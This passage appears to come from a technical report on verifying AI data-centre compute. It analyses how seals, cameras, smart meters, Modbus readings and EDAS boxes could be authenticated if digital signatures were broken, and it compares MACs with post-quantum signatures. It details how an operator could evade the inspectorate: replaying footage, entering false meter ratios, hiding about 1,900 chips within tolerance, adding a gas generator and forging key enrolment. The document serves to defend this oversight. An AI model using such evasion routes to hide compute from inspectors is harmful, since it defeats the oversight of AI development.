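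Asking a person at the site to do something unscripted, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, makes the footage harder to synthesize. A viewer might ask a technician to remove a particular cover and turn it over. But the operator could have a real technician do this at a replica rack in another building. The response would be genuine and live, and if the camera's identity depended on a forgeable signature, the viewer couldn't tell that the footage came from the wrong place.

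These tests are much stronger when the camera's signatures are secure. The camera signs each picture soon after taking it, so the operator can't add the blue spot later. To fake the spot, the operator would have to place a screen in front of the lens and make it respond to the lamps immediately, with the right position, brightness and polarisation. Challenges therefore add considerable protection to an authenticated camera, but they are a poor substitute for authentication.

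### One camera over a rack aisle

In this example, an NGSS camera watches an aisle and sends headquarters a picture every 20 seconds. An inspector examines the camera and the racks on day 0 and will return on day 30. By the end of day 29, headquarters has received 125,280 pictures. The last column assumes the operator could forge signatures from the start.

| Question on day 29 | With sound signatures | After a signature break |
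|---|---|---|
| What was in the aisle on day 0? | The inspector saw it | The inspector saw it |
| Has anyone removed equipment since? | The pictures show removals in view of the camera | Unknown |
| What does the aisle look like now? | The latest picture is at most about 20 seconds old | Unknown |
| Is the camera's housing intact? | The camera reports tampering that it detects | Unknown |
| Is the lens facing the real aisle? | Unknown without a second camera or a light test | Unknown |

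If the break came at the end of day 10, the 43,200 pictures received by then would keep their value as evidence, provided the inspectorate knew the date of the break.

Suppose the operator removes a server on day 3 and sends headquarters old pictures of an empty aisle. On day 30 the inspector finds the housing intact, compares the memory card with the list of hashes from headquarters, and sees from the card that a server was removed 27 days earlier. This works only if the card has room for all 129,600 pictures from the 30 days, about 26 gigabytes at 200 kilobytes each. Otherwise, the camera may have overwritten the pictures from day 3. The operator must also not have changed the card through forged commands or firmware. If the operator instead put a convincing screen in front of the lens, the card would match the pictures at headquarters, and the inspector would have to discover the loss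 by counting the servers.

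## Power meters, sensor data and measurements taken outside the site

A server removed from an aisle stops drawing electricity there, so power readings can back up cameras and seals. Some of these readings come from equipment that the operator doesn't own. Smart meters report to a utility over a network, and most of those in service don't depend on digital signatures, although people often assume they do.

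### The security suites of DLMS/COSEM

DLMS/COSEM is the main international standard for what a meter reports and how. Huang, Chien and colleagues, in *The Implementation of an HSM-Based Smart Meter for Supporting DLMS/COSEM Security Suite*, count more than 1,500 certified meter types in over 60 countries. The standard offers three security suites, each a fixed set of algorithms.

| Suite | Encryption with a MAC | Signature | How a new secret key reaches the meter |
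|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AES-GCM, 128-bit key | None | Encrypted under a master key already in the meter |
| 1 | AES-GCM, 128-bit key | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | The same way, or by elliptic-curve key agreement |
| 2 | AES-GCM, 256-bit key | Elliptic curve, 384-bit | The same way, or by elliptic-curve key agreement |

AES-GCM encrypts a message and attaches a MAC in one operation, and each message carries a counter to guard against replay. In Suite 0, the utility and the meter share all their keys, and reading the meter or sending it commands requires no public keys. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that most deployed meters supported only this suite. Readings from those meters could still be authenticated in cases A, B and C as long as the keys stay secret.

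The suite number alone doesn't prove that a meter uses its MAC. Gurux, which makes software for reading DLMS meters, notes that some meters don't support secured connections, while others can use authentication, encryption, or both. Encryption alone doesn't stop someone from altering the readings, because AES-GCM without its MAC works like the stream cipher that let an operator change "opened" to "closed".

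A Suite 1 meter can sign a reading, agree on a key with the utility, and then encrypt the signed message and add a MAC. In case A, the signature fails, and so do the encryption and the MAC. The DLMS User Association's *DLMS/COSEM Architecture and Protocols* (2025) lists three methods of key agreement. In one of them, both sides use only permanent keys, so calculating one private key exposes every MAC key the pair has ever agreed on.

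However, a Suite 1 meter can also use preloaded secret keys, and a MAC made with those keys remains secure after a signature break. Two identical meters can therefore differ in security, depending on how the utility configured them. As with seals, forged signatures on firmware updates can compromise even a Suite 0 meter.

Huang and colleagues describe elliptic-curve signatures as stronger authentication than the MAC in Suite 0. The signatures are stronger against a thief who copies the shared key, but not in case A. The standard is nevertheless moving towards public keys, much as Sandia's seals did. Its 2025 edition adds a chain of certificates from a DLMS root authority through the manufacturer to the individual meter, so a buyer can check that the meter is genuine.

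### British and German meters

National systems can require more than the international standard. The Smart Energy Code Company, which publishes rules for British smart metering, requires certain devices to hold two private keys, one for key agreement and one for signing. In the British design, commands that could cut off a customer's supply and commands to activate new firmware carry the sender's signature as well as a MAC. Routine readings carry only a MAC, but the meter derives the MAC key by elliptic-curve key agreement, so even these unsigned readings depend on public-key cryptography.

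Germany puts a gateway between the meters in a building and outside networks. The gateway signs the readings and sends them over TLS. On the building side, some simple wireless meters use a shared key, while others set up their own TLS connection. The change log of OMS Group's *Open Metering System Specification Vol. 2* (2023), an industry specification for such meters, lists new requirements on elliptic curves and signatures in 2019, after comments from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency.

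| System | Readings | Commands | Firmware updates | Remote readings in case A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLMS Suite 0 | MAC | MAC | Up to the manufacturer, often a signature | Sound, unless a forged update gets in |
| DLMS Suites 1 and 2 | MAC, signature, or both | MAC, signature, or both | Up to the manufacturer, often a signature | Sound only if the MAC uses preloaded keys and no forged update gets in |
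| British meters | MAC with an agreed key | Signature and MAC for the most serious | Signature | Forgeable |
| German gateways | Signature inside a TLS connection | TLS connection | Signature | Forgeable |

Normally only the utility has the meter's MAC key, so an inspectorate has to trust any figure the utility passes on. If they shared the key, either could forge readings. DLMS lets a third party exchange protected messages with a meter through the utility's system, so an inspectorate could receive readings that the meter signed and the utility only relayed. Signed readings give better assurance today, but the inspectorate would then depend on a signature that the utility doesn't need for its own bills.

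### Modbus and the meters inside a data centre

Inside a data centre, panel meters, rack power strips, backup batteries and cooling plant usually report over Modbus, BACnet or SNMP, protocols that engineers designed for networks where every device was assumed to be trustworthy.

Modbus, a protocol for reading devices such as power meters, dates from 1979. To read a meter, the operator's computer sends a request such as "device 17, send two values starting at register 100". The reply contains the device number, a code for the type of request, the length of the data and the two values. On a serial cable, the reply ends with a 16-bit checksum. The checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise, but it doesn't use a key, so anyone connected to the cable can write a false reply and calculate the right checksum for it. The version for computer networks leaves out the checksum and relies on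 the network's own error checks.

BACnet, a common protocol for building controls, has no authentication in its usual form. The first two versions of SNMP send a password in plain text with each request. Version 3 can add a message authentication code made with a shared key if the operator switches it on.

A signature break changes nothing for an inspectorate that reads an ordinary Modbus meter from abroad, because it never had any assurance that the readings were authentic. A signature added later can give the false impression that they are authentic. If the operator's server collects Modbus readings and signs a daily report, the operator could have changed any number in the report before it was signed.

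Modbus and BACnet now have secure versions that send the same messages through TLS with certificates. These versions protect the operator from intruders but give an inspectorate little assurance, because the operator owns the meter, the server and the certificates at both ends.

The operator can also falsify a reading without altering any message. When the current is large, a ring-shaped transformer around the cable produces a much smaller, proportional current. The meter measures this smaller current and multiplies it by a ratio that an electrician has entered. If the true ratio is 400 to 5 and the operator enters 320 to 5, every reading is 20 per cent too low.

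### An authenticated branch from the operator's instrument

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with instruments that belong to the plant. Ross, Baldwin and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication* that scales, pressure sensors and radiation counters send unauthenticated data. Separate instruments for the inspectorate would cost more, and there is often no room for them. Sandia and the European Commission therefore developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), a box connected between the instrument and the operator's computer that copies the data for the inspectorate.

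1. The operator's signal passes through the box on unbroken wires.
2. A receiver, connected through resistors, reads the ones and zeros without disturbing them. An isolator lets the copy out but lets nothing back into the operator's line.
3. The box groups the data into packets, adds the time and its own identity, and signs and encrypts each packet.
4. It sends the packets to a computer that belongs to the inspectorate.

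The box also regularly sends a message to show that it is still working, and it reports tampering or a disconnected instrument cable. Ross and colleagues preferred public keys so that the operator could check the signatures too, and so that neither side could forge readings that the other would have to accept. Their 2010 prototype used RSA. *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) describes a later version that uses a 233-bit elliptic-curve signature and an elliptic-curve exchange for the encryption key.

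Sandia and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, tested the system at the Springfields fuel factory in the United Kingdom, in a trial that ended in November 2015 (Thomas and Hymel, 2016, *AS41*). They put one box on a barcode scanner and another on a scale, at a portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) reports that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighings in nine months. All the copies matched the operator's records, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with its work. Combining the two streams also gave a fuller account of what happened at the portal. For example, the counts differ by 35, so an inspector could ask whether someone had scanned labels twice or skipped weighings.

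The trial shows that the copying works, but it didn't test the boxes against a cheating operator. The trial boxes lost the time whenever the power failed, and they couldn't detect that someone had unplugged the instrument cable or was sending data over its unused wires. They also lacked an enclosure to protect the keys. Hymel and Thomas describe a third generation that corrects these faults. Its clock drifts by at most about two and a half minutes a year, and it destroys its keys within about 50 microseconds of detecting an intrusion. The parts cost about $370 per box in a batch of ten.

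In case A, the operator can unplug the cable on the inspectorate's side, without opening the box, and connect a computer that signs invented readings and sends the regular heartbeat messages. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the elliptic-curve exchange fails too. Comparing the copy with the operator's own records won't expose the forgery, because the operator can change both. If the inspectorate's computer is in the same sealed enclosure as the box, an inspector can collect the readings by hand, though the earlier warning about forged commands and firmware still applies.

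Ross and colleagues designed the software so that a message authentication code (MAC) could replace the signature. With a MAC, remote reading would still work if the signature scheme were broken, but the two sides would lose the mutual protection the designers wanted.

A similar box could copy Modbus readings in a data centre. Many Modbus meters use RS-485, a type of serial cable that the trial version supported. The third generation supports only the older RS-232, though Hymel and Thomas say it would be simple to extend. The box would have to copy requests as well as replies, because a Modbus reply doesn't include the address of the register its values came from. Meters that send readings directly over a computer network would need a different tap.

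EDAS also signs whatever the instrument sends. If the operator enters a current ratio that makes the reading 20 per cent too low, the inspectorate receives an authentic copy of that wrong reading. Ross and colleagues want the box as close to the sensor as possible, with the cable in a tamper-indicating conduit, but this protects the signal only after it leaves the instrument.

### Measurements that bypass the operator's data path

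To test the instrument itself, the inspectorate needs a measurement that the operator's equipment didn't produce. It could measure the current in a cable with its own meter, use the utility's meter at the substation, or observe the site by satellite. The percentages in the table are typical values; the actual error depends on the equipment and how the inspector uses it.

| Check | Who could still falsify it | Precision | Cryptography left on the inspectorate's side |
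|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's clamp meter | The operator, by shifting load or concealing a cable | About 1 to 3 per cent, for one cable at one moment | None, if the inspector carries the notes home |
| Utility meter at the substation | The utility, or a state that controls it | About 0.5 per cent of the energy, including the transformers that feed the meter | Whatever protects the utility's report; none if an inspector reads the display |
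| Thermal satellite image | The operator, by moving heat elsewhere; the image supplier | Running or idle, with power uncertain by tens of per cent | The supplier's downloads and file signatures |
| Optical satellite image | The operator, with dummy or covered equipment; the image supplier | Number and size of coolers and transformers | The supplier's downloads and file signatures |

A clamp meter closes around a single conductor and measures current by sensing the magnetic field, so nobody has to disconnect anything. To calculate power, the inspector also has to measure the voltage and the timing between voltage and current. A site that draws 100 MW might have 50 transformers of 2 MW each, every one delivering nearly 2,900 amperes per phase at 400 volts. If an inspector measures them one after another, the operator has time to move work from machines on the transformers not yet measured to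 machines on those already measured. Several inspectors working at once, or clamps left in place for a day, would make that harder. A clamp left behind and read from abroad needs authentication like any other remote device.

The substation has only one connection to measure, but it runs at a very high voltage. At 132,000 volts, the whole site draws about 440 amperes per phase. An inspector can't put a hand-held clamp on such a line and has to measure the small currents from the transformers that feed the utility's meter. This checks the meter but not the transformers, so an inspectorate that distrusts the utility would have to install its own transformers.

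Whether the utility can be trusted depends on who the adversary is. A private operator may have no influence over it, but a government that is part of the cheating can order it to change its figures. A signature doesn't protect against this, because the utility would sign the false figures itself. A foreign grid company might provide a check, but only on the total flow between the two countries, in which 3 MW would be too small to notice.

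Satellites can image a site's heat without the data passing through the site. Landsat 8 and 9 record heat in pixels about 100 metres wide, so a large hall covers only a few of them. Commercial sensors have reached about 3.5 metres, enough to show which coolers on a roof are running. Estimating power use from these images is much harder, because wind carries heat away and cooling towers release much of their heat as water vapour, which barely warms the surfaces the satellite sees. An operator can also predict when most satellites will pass and reduce the site's load for an hour.

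If digital signatures were broken, someone could replace an image on its way to the inspectorate. But the file comes from a supplier in another country, so the operator would have to get into a network it doesn't run. The inspectorate can make this harder by buying images from two suppliers or collecting the files in person, but it has no such choice about the network inside the operator's building.

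### Worked example: 100 MW at the substation and 92 MW inside

Nuclear inspectors similarly compare their own measurements with the operator's accounts. According to the IAEA, they count items to find missing ones, and use measurements accurate to a few per cent to find items with a part missing. To detect small amounts diverted over a long time, they need laboratory analysis with an error typically below 1 per cent. At a data centre, the substation meter can be used to detect small diversions over a long time.

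Suppose the meter on the site's grid connection shows a steady 100 MW, while the operator's internal meters add up to 92 MW, with 72 MW going to the computing equipment and 20 MW to cooling and everything else. The site has no generators of its own. Not all of the missing 8 MW is suspicious, because some energy turns into heat before it reaches the internal meters.

The computing equipment gets its power through backup units that deliver 96 per cent of what they take in, so the units draw 72 ÷ 0.96 = 75 MW. Adding 20 MW for cooling gives 95 MW. Transformers and cables lose 2 per cent of the incoming power, so the substation should show 95 ÷ 0.98 = 96.9 MW. Losses therefore account for 4.9 MW of the difference, leaving 3.1 MW unexplained.

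| Source of error | Assumed range | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Internal meters | All 1 per cent high or all 1 per cent low | ±1.0 MW |
| Backup units | 95 to 97 per cent efficient | ±0.8 MW |
| Transformers and cables | 1.5 to 2.5 per cent lost | ±0.5 MW |
| Substation meter | 0.5 per cent | ±0.5 MW |

If these errors are independent, they typically combine to about 1.4 MW, less than half of the gap. Even if they all favour the operator, about 0.3 MW remains unexplained. The first row is deliberately pessimistic. If 1,000 equally loaded meters had independent errors, the error in their sum would be only about 0.03 per cent. But meters of the same model may share a fault, and an operator can enter the same false ratio in all of them.

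The inspectorate now has good reason to look for an unmetered load, but not yet proof of one. The operator may have forgotten to include a pump house. At about 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of the server, 3 MW could run 2,000 chips of the H100 type. A group of 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, draws about 24 kW. That is 0.024 per cent of the site's power, far too little for this comparison to reveal. An operator who knows the tolerances could hide many more chips, perhaps 1,900 if the inspectorate raises an alarm only above 2.8 MW. To reduce that number, the inspectorate should first calibrate a sample of the internal meters and measure the losses in the backup units, which would help more than a better substation meter.

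An operator that can change the internal readings can hide the gap by reporting 23 MW for cooling instead of 20, which makes the figures balance exactly. It could always do this with plain Modbus meters, and it could do so with EDAS boxes after a signature break. The outside reading still fixes the total, so the operator can mislabel the 3 MW but can't leave it out. An inspector with a clamp meter on the cooling supply would measure 20 MW, 13 per cent less than reported, a difference well above the clamp's error.

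If the operator can also forge the substation reading, it can leave the internal figures alone and report 96.9 MW, and everything will look right from abroad. However, an electricity meter keeps a running total of energy that only goes up, and the false reports don't change it. After 30 days the display shows 72,000 MWh more than at the last visit, while the reports add up to about 69,800 MWh. The difference of 2,200 MWh is six times the meter's error. An inspector can find it by comparing the two totals, provided that the meter's seal is intact and nobody has altered its settings or firmware. The meter's total doesn't show in which hours the extra power flowed, so it can't restore the detail lost from the remote readings.

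None of this works if the hidden chips get their electricity from another source. If the operator installs a 3 MW gas generator behind the substation meter, the meter correctly shows 96.9 MW, the internal meters correctly add up to 92 MW, and the readings are consistent without any forged messages. An optical image might show the generator's exhaust stack, and an on-site inspector might find the fuel line or a cable that is missing from the plans.

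## Replacing the signature without sending a person

Inspectors have to search for hidden generators in person even if digital signatures are secure. But many other visits would be needed only because signatures could no longer be trusted, and an inspectorate could avoid those by giving its devices a better way to authenticate their readings.

The case for replacing the signature remotely is strong. Hash-based signatures and MACs remain secure in cases A, B and C, and NIST has standards for both. AWS already offers ML-DSA signatures in its commercial key service, so headquarters could buy part of what it needs. Headquarters can send new software to a thousand seals in an afternoon, while an inspector has to walk from rack to rack. An inspectorate that switched in time might never need to go back to hand-checked seals.

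This argument mostly holds for devices still in the workshop. It is weaker for devices already in the field, and every replacement for the signature has drawbacks.

### Shared-key MACs

The usual way to make a MAC from a hash function is called HMAC. Mukhortova compares it with digital signatures in a poster on inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty. For a secret key K and a message M, the check value is:

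HMAC(K, M) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The symbol ⊕ combines the key K with each of two fixed bit patterns, ipad and opad, to make two different keys. The seal hashes the first key together with the message, then hashes the second key together with the result. Hashing only once would be unsafe with some common hash functions, because someone who had seen a valid check value could add text to the end of the message and calculate the new value without the key.

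This takes very little computation, and the result is only 32 bytes long. There is no public key to attack with Shor's algorithm, and a 256-bit secret key is far too long to find with Grover's search.

Staff can load a key into each seal in the inspectorate's workshop. They generate 32 random bytes, transfer them to the seal over a cable, store a copy at headquarters under the seal's number and destroy any other copies. The keys for a thousand seals take up only 32 kilobytes, so they are easy to store but also easy to steal. Headquarters could instead calculate each seal's key from one master key and the seal's number. It would then have only one secret to protect, but anyone who stole it could forge messages from every seal.

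### Disputes between rivals

A MAC is weak evidence in a dispute because anyone who can check it can also forge it. Suppose headquarters receives a message that seal 41 is open, and the operator denies that anyone touched the rack. Headquarters can trust the MAC because it knows it didn't write the message, but nobody else knows that. If two rival states inspect each other, each holds the keys for the seals on the other's territory, so an accusation comes down to one rival's word against the other's.

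The designers of the test-ban treaty's monitoring network faced this problem on a larger scale because many states rely on the same sensors. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring, and Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposes a public-key system to manage the keys.

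One partial remedy is to give each party its own key. If five governments each load a secret key into the seal, the seal can attach five MACs to every message, and no government can forge the MAC meant for another. Each government then has first-hand evidence that doesn't depend on the inspectorate. The five MACs take up 160 bytes in total, and it would take 76 recipients for the MACs to exceed the size of the smallest ML-DSA signature.

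A government can still lie about whether its own MAC was valid. If four governments confirm a message and the operator's own government rejects it, outsiders have to decide whom to believe. The four confirmations may be good enough when those governments have no common interest, but in an agreement between two rivals, there is no other government to confirm the message. All five governments must also trust that the seal doesn't leak their keys to one another.

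In another method, TESLA, the seal reveals its keys after using them. Before installation, the seal generates a random number and hashes it 1,826 times, once for each day of a five-year life. Everyone receives the final result. The seal then uses the numbers as MAC keys in reverse order, one a day, and reveals each key the next day. Anyone can hash a revealed key to confirm that it produces the previously published number, then use the key to check the previous day's MACs. A government that received a message before the seal revealed the key for that day knows that only the seal could have made the message.

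TESLA needs only a hash function, so it works even in case C. But anyone can forge a message for a given day once that day's key is public, so the method convinces only those who received the message before then. It also delays the check by a day, or by an hour if the seal changes keys hourly. And the seal needs a clock that the operator can't adjust, because it would reveal the key too early if the clock ran ahead.

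The parties could also lock the checking key inside a jointly examined box at headquarters. The box would be able to test MACs but never make them, so a third party could use it to check a disputed message. The sensitive device would now be in the inspectorate's own building, and the inspectorate's rivals would have to worry about tampering.

### One-time MACs

HMAC is secure only if its hash function has no hidden flaw. A one-time MAC avoids even that assumption, because its security doesn't depend on the forger's computing power.

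Suppose, for example, that the seal and headquarters share two secret numbers, 17 and 40, for a single message only. The code for "open" is 8 and the code for "closed" is 3. To authenticate "open", the seal multiplies 8 by 17, adds 40 and takes the remainder after dividing by 101, which gives a check value of 75. The operator intercepts the message and wants to send "closed" instead, which needs the check value 91.

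The operator knows the method, the code 8 and the value 75, but 101 pairs of secret numbers fit these, one for each possible first number from 0 to 100. Each pair gives a different check value for "closed". All 101 values are equally likely, so the operator could only guess, even with an infinitely fast computer. If the seal used the same pair for another message, the operator could work out both numbers with school algebra.

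A real system replaces 101 with a prime number of about 128 bits, which makes the chance of a successful guess negligible. Each pair of secret numbers takes 32 bytes. A seal that reports every ten minutes for five years sends 6 × 24 × 365.25 × 5 = 262,980 messages, so it needs 8.4 megabytes of key material. The seal can safely reuse the multiplier and change only the number it adds, which halves the total to 4.2 megabytes. With a new pair for every message, 500 racks would need 4.2 gigabytes, and one camera taking a picture every 20 seconds would need about 250 megabytes. All of this fits on cheap memory cards.

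One practical problem is that the numbers must be truly random, because a list that software generated from a short key is no stronger than that software. The MAC in AES-GCM, which smart meters use, has the same structure, but AES calculates the number that the meter adds, so its security depends on AES. The list is also harder to erase quickly. A seal can destroy a 32-byte key almost instantly when someone drills into it, but wiping megabytes of flash memory can take seconds. The designer can encrypt the list under a short key and erase only that key, but someone who opens the housing would then face an ordinary cipher instead of an unbreakable one.

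One-time MACs don't help with disputes either. An ordinary MAC with a 256-bit key is enough for most seals, but one-time MACs are an easy precaution against a failure that goes beyond case C.

### Post-quantum signatures

Only a signature gives rivals evidence that neither of them could have forged, so it matters how large the replacement signatures are and how much computing time and energy they need. The estimates below assume a battery-powered seal whose processor runs at 48 MHz, draws 20 milliwatts and computes 10,000 hashes a second.

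| Method | Size in bytes | Time per message | Energy for 263,000 messages | Fails in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC, for comparison | 32 | Under 0.001 s | Under 0.01 Wh | None of the three cases |
| ECDSA, 256-bit curve | 64 | Under 0.1 s | Under 0.2 Wh | A, B and C |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 0.08 s | 0.1 Wh | B and C |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 0.2 s | 0.3 Wh | B and C |
| SLH-DSA-128s, small version | 7,856 | 220 s | 320 Wh | None |
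| SLH-DSA-128f, fast version | 17,088 | 10 s | 15 Wh | None |
| LMS, two layers | 1,852 | 1 s | 1.5 Wh | None, unless the seal reuses a key |
| XMSS, one layer | 2,820 | 7 s | 10 Wh | None, unless the seal reuses a key |

ECDSA is the usual elliptic-curve signature scheme. The ML-DSA times come from published tests on the Cortex-M4, a common small processor, where ML-DSA-44 takes about 4 million clock cycles. The times for the hash-based schemes are calculated from the number of hashes each needs. A different processor could change any of these times several-fold, so an inspectorate should measure energy use on its own seal before choosing a scheme.

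The differences are large enough to remain despite such errors. With the small version of SLH-DSA, signing alone would drain nearly five large lithium cells of about 70 watt-hours each and keep the processor busy for more than a third of the time. ML-DSA takes about as much computing as the signatures it replaces, and its main drawback is size. If the seal's radio draws 60 milliwatts and sends 250 kilobits a second, sending an ML-DSA-44 signature takes more than twice as much energy as making it. *The Qey* (2025), a study of post-quantum login tokens, lists large keys and signatures and a lack of specialised hardware among the main obstacles.

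The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises users of the current standards to pick the highest security level each application can support. For a seal with a cable and mains power, that level is ML-DSA-87. Choosing it would do little good in case B, because an attack might break every level.

In theory, LMS looks like the best choice for a battery-powered seal that has to survive all three cases. But the NSA approves it only for software and firmware, where one office carefully signs a few files a year. A seal that signs its own readings with LMS would have to manage its key state by itself.

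### The danger of reusing a key

An LMS or XMSS key is a long list of small keys, each of which can sign only one message. A tree of hashes combines them into a single public key. The device must keep a record, called its state, of which small keys it has used.

Using a small key twice can let the operator forge signatures. For example, in the simple hash-based signature with a hash of only four bits, the device has two secret numbers for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and reveals the one that matches. If it signs a message with the hash 0110 and then another with the hash 1100, it has revealed both numbers for the first and third bits. The operator can then also sign any message with the hash 0100 or 1110. LMS and XMSS compress this scheme to save space, which makes reuse more dangerous. With two signatures from the same small key, an ordinary computer may be able to forge another.

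A device can reuse a key by accident, for instance when a technician restores it from a backup. A hostile operator can also cause reuse on purpose. If a camera signs and sends a picture before recording that it has used the key, the operator can cut the power between those steps and make the camera use that key again.

The device should therefore update its record before it signs. It can also reserve keys in blocks of 100 and skip the rest of a block after a power failure. Two layers, each with 1,024 keys, provide 1,048,576 signatures, about 786,000 more than the seal needs, so the device could lose a whole block more than 7,800 times. Reserving keys in blocks also cuts memory writes from 263,000 to about 2,600, which reduces wear on the flash memory.

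*Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (Herzinger, Heise et al., 2025) proposes a time-based way to manage the state of a certificate authority. A seal that reports every ten minutes could use the same idea by giving each ten-minute slot its own key. The seal would then not have to record which keys it had used, but an operator who could turn back its clock could make it reuse a key.

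Using two layers also shortens setup. A single LMS tree for a million messages gives signatures of only 1,140 bytes, but the seal would need eight days to compute the about 7 billion hashes needed to build the tree. A layer of 1,024 keys takes about 11 minutes. A desktop computer could build the large tree much faster, but then the private key would exist outside the seal, and someone with a copy could sign the same slot twice.

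### Combining methods

*Protecting your data's integrity with a Quantum-safe hybrid digital signature scheme* (Arquero and Craig, 2024) describes a hybrid signature for IBM computers that uses Dilithium, the scheme behind ML-DSA. Headquarters must require both signatures to be valid; otherwise, the operator only has to break the weaker scheme.

Pairing ML-DSA-44 with two-layer LMS takes 4,272 bytes per message, a little over half the size of the smallest SLH-DSA signature. The pair would also stay secure after a mistake with the LMS state, as long as lattice cryptography remains secure. Schemes from other branches of mathematics could make smaller or faster partners, but their security record is mixed. *Quantum-resistant authentication* (González-Tablas and González Vasco, 2025) notes that many promising schemes based on systems of quadratic equations have proved insecure. An attack also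 broke SIDH and SIKE, two schemes based on maps between elliptic curves, although others in the same family remain unbroken.

An inspectorate may do better to pair ML-DSA with a MAC that uses a hand-loaded key than with a second signature. The MAC adds only 32 bytes and almost no computation. If the lattice cryptography behind ML-DSA were broken, headquarters could still trust its remote readings because of the MAC, and would lose only the ability to prove to others that they are authentic. This combination suits a seal better than a bank, since a seal has only one main recipient and starts out in that recipient's workshop.

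### Equipment already in the field

Product descriptions rarely give the details that determine whether an inspectorate can update a device or has to replace it, but the designs discussed so far allow a first guess.

| Equipment | Likely change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia's shared-key seal | None | Delivery of firmware may still rely on signatures |
| CoCIM | MAC on the main processor, or new hardware | Sandia built its signature processor for elliptic curves |
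| NGSS camera | New hardware | Public keys protect pictures, storage, settings and connection |
| EDAS box | MAC in place of the signature | Loss of the mutual protection that both sides wanted |
| DLMS Suite 1 meter | Preloaded secret keys instead of agreed ones | The utility controls the settings |
| Commercial camera | Whatever the manufacturer offers | The secure chip may support only a few algorithms |

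Even a device with plenty of memory may be unable to update the small program in permanent memory that checks the main firmware's signature at start-up. If that program accepts only RSA, an operator who can forge RSA signatures can replace the new firmware, along with its ML-DSA signatures. Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, says that making new hardware fully upgradable will probably require a quantum-resistant signature for this root of trust.

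New firmware must also be tested. The independent body that looks for weaknesses in the IAEA's seals would have to examine them again, as would any other inspectorate that shares the device. The operator also has a say, since the update could contain a hidden way to spy on the site. For a utility's meter, the authority that approves meters for billing may need to approve the change. Commercial products used in US national security systems must similarly pass two official validation processes. Each review takes time, and the old signature may fail before all the reviews are finished.

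A partial changeover can leave every device exposed. Stern points out that when 99 per cent of a large network has moved, an attacker can still use one of the remaining devices to pose as any other. Suppose seal 41 has switched to ML-DSA, but headquarters still accepts elliptic-curve certificates because 20 old seals need them. The operator can still forge an elliptic-curve certificate in seal 41's name. Headquarters can prevent this by recording which method each seal must use and rejecting the others. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports a similar NSA warning against leaving old settings switched on after an update.

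### Enrolling the new key

A new signature scheme needs a new key pair, and headquarters has to learn the new public key. The seal can send it in a message signed with the old key, which is safe as long as the old signature scheme is sound. Once that scheme is broken, the operator can generate its own ML-DSA key, sign it with the seal's old key and enrol it under the seal's name. The operator can then forge messages that carry valid post-quantum signatures.

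The new key therefore has to come through a channel that doesn't rely on the old signature. Mosca (2026) calls this the original trust architecture, in which people establish keys through a trusted channel and then use them to protect messages on channels they don't trust. For a seal on a rack, the trusted channel is usually an inspector who connects to it by cable. The inspector examines the housing, compares the firmware with the reference copy, has the seal generate a new key pair and takes the public key back to the inspectorate. If the inspectorate chooses a MAC, the inspector loads a secret key instead. One such visit can allow the inspectorate to resume reading the seal remotely for years.

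Local staff do this work in the test-ban organisation's network. The CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* was a three-day course in April 2026 on generating key pairs, requesting certificates and installing them at monitoring stations. The 2025 edition names five models of digitiser, the device that turns a sensor's signal into data. An AI inspectorate couldn't leave the same job to the operator's staff, because anyone who handles the keys unobserved can replace them with different ones.

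An inspectorate that prepares early can avoid the visit in two ways. It can enrol the new keys remotely while the old signatures are still sound and archive the messages with reliable dates, but this fails if a state has already broken the old scheme in secret. The safer way is to put a spare key into the seal before it leaves the workshop. A 32-byte MAC key takes up almost no room, and the seal can leave it unused until headquarters switches over.

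Hardman discusses a related idea called pre-rotation. A device publishes its current public key along with the hash of its next one. When it switches keys, it reveals the next key, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. An operator who has broken the current key can't enrol a different successor, because its hash wouldn't match. The next key can belong to a post-quantum scheme, provided the device already has the software to use it.

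Mailing a new seal to the site is a less complete solution. The seal could leave the workshop with sound keys, and the operator's staff could attach it. Headquarters would then know that the messages came from the new seal, but not whether it was on the right rack or what happened after the old seal was removed and before the new one arrived.

An inspectorate whose seals cannot be updated also has to start earlier than the usual advice for signatures implies. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, Preneel (2026) takes the year in which a suitable quantum computer might arrive and subtracts the time the migration takes and the time the data must stay protected. If the computer arrives in 2040, the migration takes four years and the data must stay secret for ten, the work has to start in 2026. For signatures, Preneel sets the protection period at about zero, which moves the start to 2036. But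 if the last seal bought with the old signature stays on a rack for ten years and cannot be updated, the migration takes 14 years instead of four, and the work again has to start in 2026.

### Keeping public keys secret

An inspectorate that can't replace its devices in time might try to hide their public keys, since an attacker needs the public key to use Shor's algorithm. Headquarters is often the only party that has to check a seal's messages, so in principle nobody else needs the key.

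However, the operator can work out the public key from signed messages. In the toy RSA example, suppose headquarters keeps the number 55 secret, but the operator knows the exponent 3, which is usually a standard value. The operator records one message with the hash 13 and the signature 7, and another with the hash 9 and the signature 4. It then calculates 7³ − 13 = 330 and 4³ − 9 = 55. Both results must be multiples of the secret number, and the largest number that divides them both is 55. The same method works on full-sized RSA keys when the signatures use the older format. For ECDSA, a single signed message narrows the public key down to a few candidates.

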